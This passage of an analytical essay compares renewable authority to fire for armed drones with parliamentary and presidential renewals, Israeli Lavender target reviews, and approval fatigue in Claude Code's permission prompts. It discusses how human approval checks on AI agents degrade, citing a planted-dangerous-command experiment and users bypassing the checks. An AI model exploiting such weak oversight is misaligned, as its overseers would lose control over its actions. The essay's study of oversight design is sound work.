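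Common Dreams, a news site, quotes a source called B. on how the reviews became less thorough. At first the officers checked that the machine had not become confused, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system" and they checked only that the target was a man. B. handled dozens of targets a day and claimed to have added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Drivers learn to satisfy a vigilance device in a similar way, but habit may not be the only reason the officers checked less. Another officer told UPI (2024) of constant pressure from superiors. UPI also quotes an officer whose words match B.'s, so both reports probably rely on the same source.

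An officer could carry out the reported check attentively and still miss the main danger. Listening for a male voice might reveal that a woman was using a militant's phone, but not that the militant had given the phone to his son or that the software had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter. An officer renewing authority to fire could fail in the same way if he checked the road carefully every ten minutes but looked for the wrong thing.

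The Israeli military calls the central claims about Lavender false. In a June 2024 statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF's rules require an analyst to identify each target and an authorized intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

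Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the military's and the sources' accounts are partly consistent, and that the main ethical and legal issue is what happens after the machine's initial screening. The military describes what its rules require, while the sources describe what they say they did early in the war. Both could be accurate, because an officer can complete a required review in 20 seconds. The testimony makes it plausible that approval became a formality for some officers, but nobody can tell how common this was without a count of the targets they refused or should have refused.

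### Permission prompts

The AI company Anthropic's Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. It was originally set to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The percentage doesn't show whether users are judging each command, because users who refused every bad command and approved the rest would also approve 97% if 3% of commands were bad.

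When Claude instead presents a plan for a piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. They evidently push back more on larger questions, though a user may reject a plan because he prefers another approach, not because he has seen a danger. An army might likewise get more thought from an officer by asking her to approve a plan for the next hour than by asking her to extend the authority she has held for the last ten minutes, but she would then be approving attacks further in advance.

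Anthropic also arranged an experiment that measured attention more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

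If an officer caught 13.6% of bad intervals, 0.87% of the intervals she renewed would be bad. If she caught 5%, the figure would be 0.95%. Both figures are close to the result when nine renewals in ten are rote. With six groups of drones, she would reach her fiftieth prompt in less than an hour and a half.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a commander would. They were not working on their own projects, and some may have read the command without recognising the danger. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and may exaggerate how much any one tester tired. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if trained officers did four times as well as the testers, they would still miss almost half of the bad intervals.

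By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. In August Anthropic began making the automatic check the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Authority to fire is at least as serious as those changes, so the company's solution for routine commands is a weak precedent for letting software handle the officer's renewals.

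### An army that Parliament must renew

Legislatures also renew military authority, at intervals long enough for debate. In Britain, the Armed Forces Act 2006 provides the legal basis for military command, discipline and justice. Mills (2026) explains in *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that Parliament must pass a new Act every five years to keep the 2006 Act in force. In the years between, ministers extend it with an annual order that Parliament approves.

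The requirement to renew the Armed Forces Act 2006 goes back to the Bill of Rights of 1689, which made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Hansard's *Armed Forces Bill (First sitting)* (2026) records the armed forces minister, Al Carns, telling a committee in March that the 2006 Act would expire on 14 December 2026 without renewal. The opposition did not object to the renewal clause, and the committee agreed to it after exchanging courtesies for a few minutes.

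The rest of the bill was more contentious. In October the House of Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 and added a minimum standard for military housing, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*. Ayes and Noes' *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) shows that on 24 November the House of Commons voted on whether to reject two of the Lords' amendments and propose its own changes. The two Houses were still exchanging amendments on 27 November, 17 days before the Act was due to expire, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill*.

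The peers who voted for better housing did not question whether Britain should have an army. But the government needed the bill by a fixed date and could not simply abandon it, which probably gave the peers more bargaining power. Periodic renewal can therefore give a legislature leverage even when nobody intends to refuse it.

Politicians came closer to refusing in early 1784. Charles James Fox and his allies, who had a majority in the Commons, threatened to hold up the Mutiny Bill, the annual forerunner of today's Act, to force William Pitt from office. Their majority shrank, and they let the bill pass in March. Parliament had also let the Mutiny Act lapse for some years after 1698, in peacetime, and the army continued without it.

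Politicians rarely refuse to renew the Act, partly because refusal would affect everyone in uniform. Mills writes that without the Act it would be impossible to maintain the system of command and discipline, and few politicians would risk that over a single objection. The officer's refusal would have a much smaller effect, stopping some drones for a short time. To make her feel freer to refuse, an army could ask her to renew each group of drones separately, so that if she had doubts about one road she could refuse there without disarming the rest. But she would then face more prompts, and more of them would become routine.

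### Emergencies that presidents renew

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets presidents renew their own emergency powers. Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to special powers under other laws. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends it to Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

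Presidents have allowed other emergencies to end, so renewal is not automatic. But a president can renew his powers without anyone else's consent, and Congress has to act to stop him. The original law let the two chambers end an emergency without his signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that method unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which he can veto. In 2019 it voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

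Under the American law, therefore, the president controls the renewal and can usually block the kill switch. In Britain the government must get the renewal from Parliament. A commander who renewed his own drones' authority to fire would be in the president's position. A missed renewal might reveal that he had died or that the link had broken, but having to renew would not restrain him.

### Ending authority by doing nothing

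The best argument for renewable authority holds even if most renewals are rote. Suppose a rebel colonel seizes the control station and orders the drones to fire on a crowd in the capital. With a kill switch, a loyal officer would have to get a stop order to 200 drones over a network the colonel controls. With renewable authority, he needs her to keep pressing the renewal button. If she walks out, hides or dies, or if anyone jams the network, the drones lose their authority to fire within ten minutes.

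She could do this even after months of renewing by habit. To notice a bus on the video, she has to be looking at the right moment. A coup is much harder to miss, and she has to realise only once that the colonel has arrested her general. The calculation above assigns no value to a rote renewal. That is reasonable for a danger she can see only by studying the screen, but too harsh for one that everybody in the building is talking about.

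Silence is also easier than open defiance, because an officer who misses a renewal can blame the radio, while one who sends a countermand has plainly taken a side. If Parliament refused to renew the British Act, commanders would lose the legal basis for punishing disobedience, so soldiers could refuse orders with less to fear. Their rifles would still work, though, whereas the clock in a drone would stop it from firing whether or not anyone chose to respect the lapse.

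A careful usurper would try to hide that he was seizing power. A colonel might announce that the general was ill and that he was acting in the general's place. If the renewal prompts arrived as usual, an officer in the habit of pressing the button would have no particular reason to stop, which would help the colonel. Renewal therefore protects better against an open seizure of power than against a gradual or disputed one.

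An officer bribed by the enemy could also abuse the power to withhold renewal. She could disarm the drones in the middle of a battle by doing nothing, and afterwards she too could blame a radio failure.

### Coercion, stolen keys and deputies

The colonel could hold a pistol to the officer's head to make her renew. A button press is easy to compel because it takes a second and he can see whether she has done it. Shooting her would end her renewals, so she has some protection until he finds somebody else who can renew. Devitt does not hold people morally responsible for decisions that others coerce them into, so the officer would not be to blame for the renewal logged under her name.

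Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch them off but silently calls the police. A control station could have a similar code that looked like a renewal but let the authority lapse. This would protect the crowd better than it protected her, because the colonel would discover the trick when the drones stopped firing.

The colonel might not need the officer. The drones would recognise a renewal by its cryptographic key, a secret number stored at the control station. If the colonel copied the key, he could keep renewing the drones' authority to fire even if the officer stayed silent. She would have to send the drones a message cancelling the key, and that message would have to get through, as with a kill switch. Headquarters could limit how long a stolen key worked by issuing a new one every midnight. A thief who copied the key at noon could then renew for 12 hours. Replacing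 keys more often would shorten that time but cause more false lapses, because a new key might fail to arrive.

Delegation may be the hardest of these problems to solve, because an army needs it. Officers sleep, fall ill and die, so several people would need the power to renew. Suppose five people have it, each has a 20% chance of refusing the colonel, and each misses one renewal in 100 in ordinary service. If they act independently, the results depend on how many must renew.

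| Who must renew | Chance that the colonel gets a renewal | Chance of a false lapse at each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 80% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | Almost none |
| Any three of five | 94% | 0.001% |
| All five | 33% | 4.9% |

Letting any one of the five renew almost eliminates false lapses, but the colonel then needs only one willing person. Requiring all five to renew cuts his chance to a third but causes more than two false lapses in an average shift. Requiring three of the five is reliable in ordinary service but gives him a better chance than a single holder would.

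Real holders would influence each other. One open refusal might encourage the rest, which would make all these arrangements safer. But if the colonel could appoint new holders, he would soon have five who never refused.

An army could therefore make the appointments expire as well. The officers might renew the drones' authority every ten minutes, while a minister outside the chain of command renewed the officers' power to do so every month. The minister would have time to consider each renewal and could end the colonel's authority by withholding the next one, provided the drones checked for it. That could come a month too late for the crowd in the capital, but it would stop the colonel from keeping the drones armed indefinitely, unless he could also sign the monthly renewal himself, as an American president can renew a national emergency.
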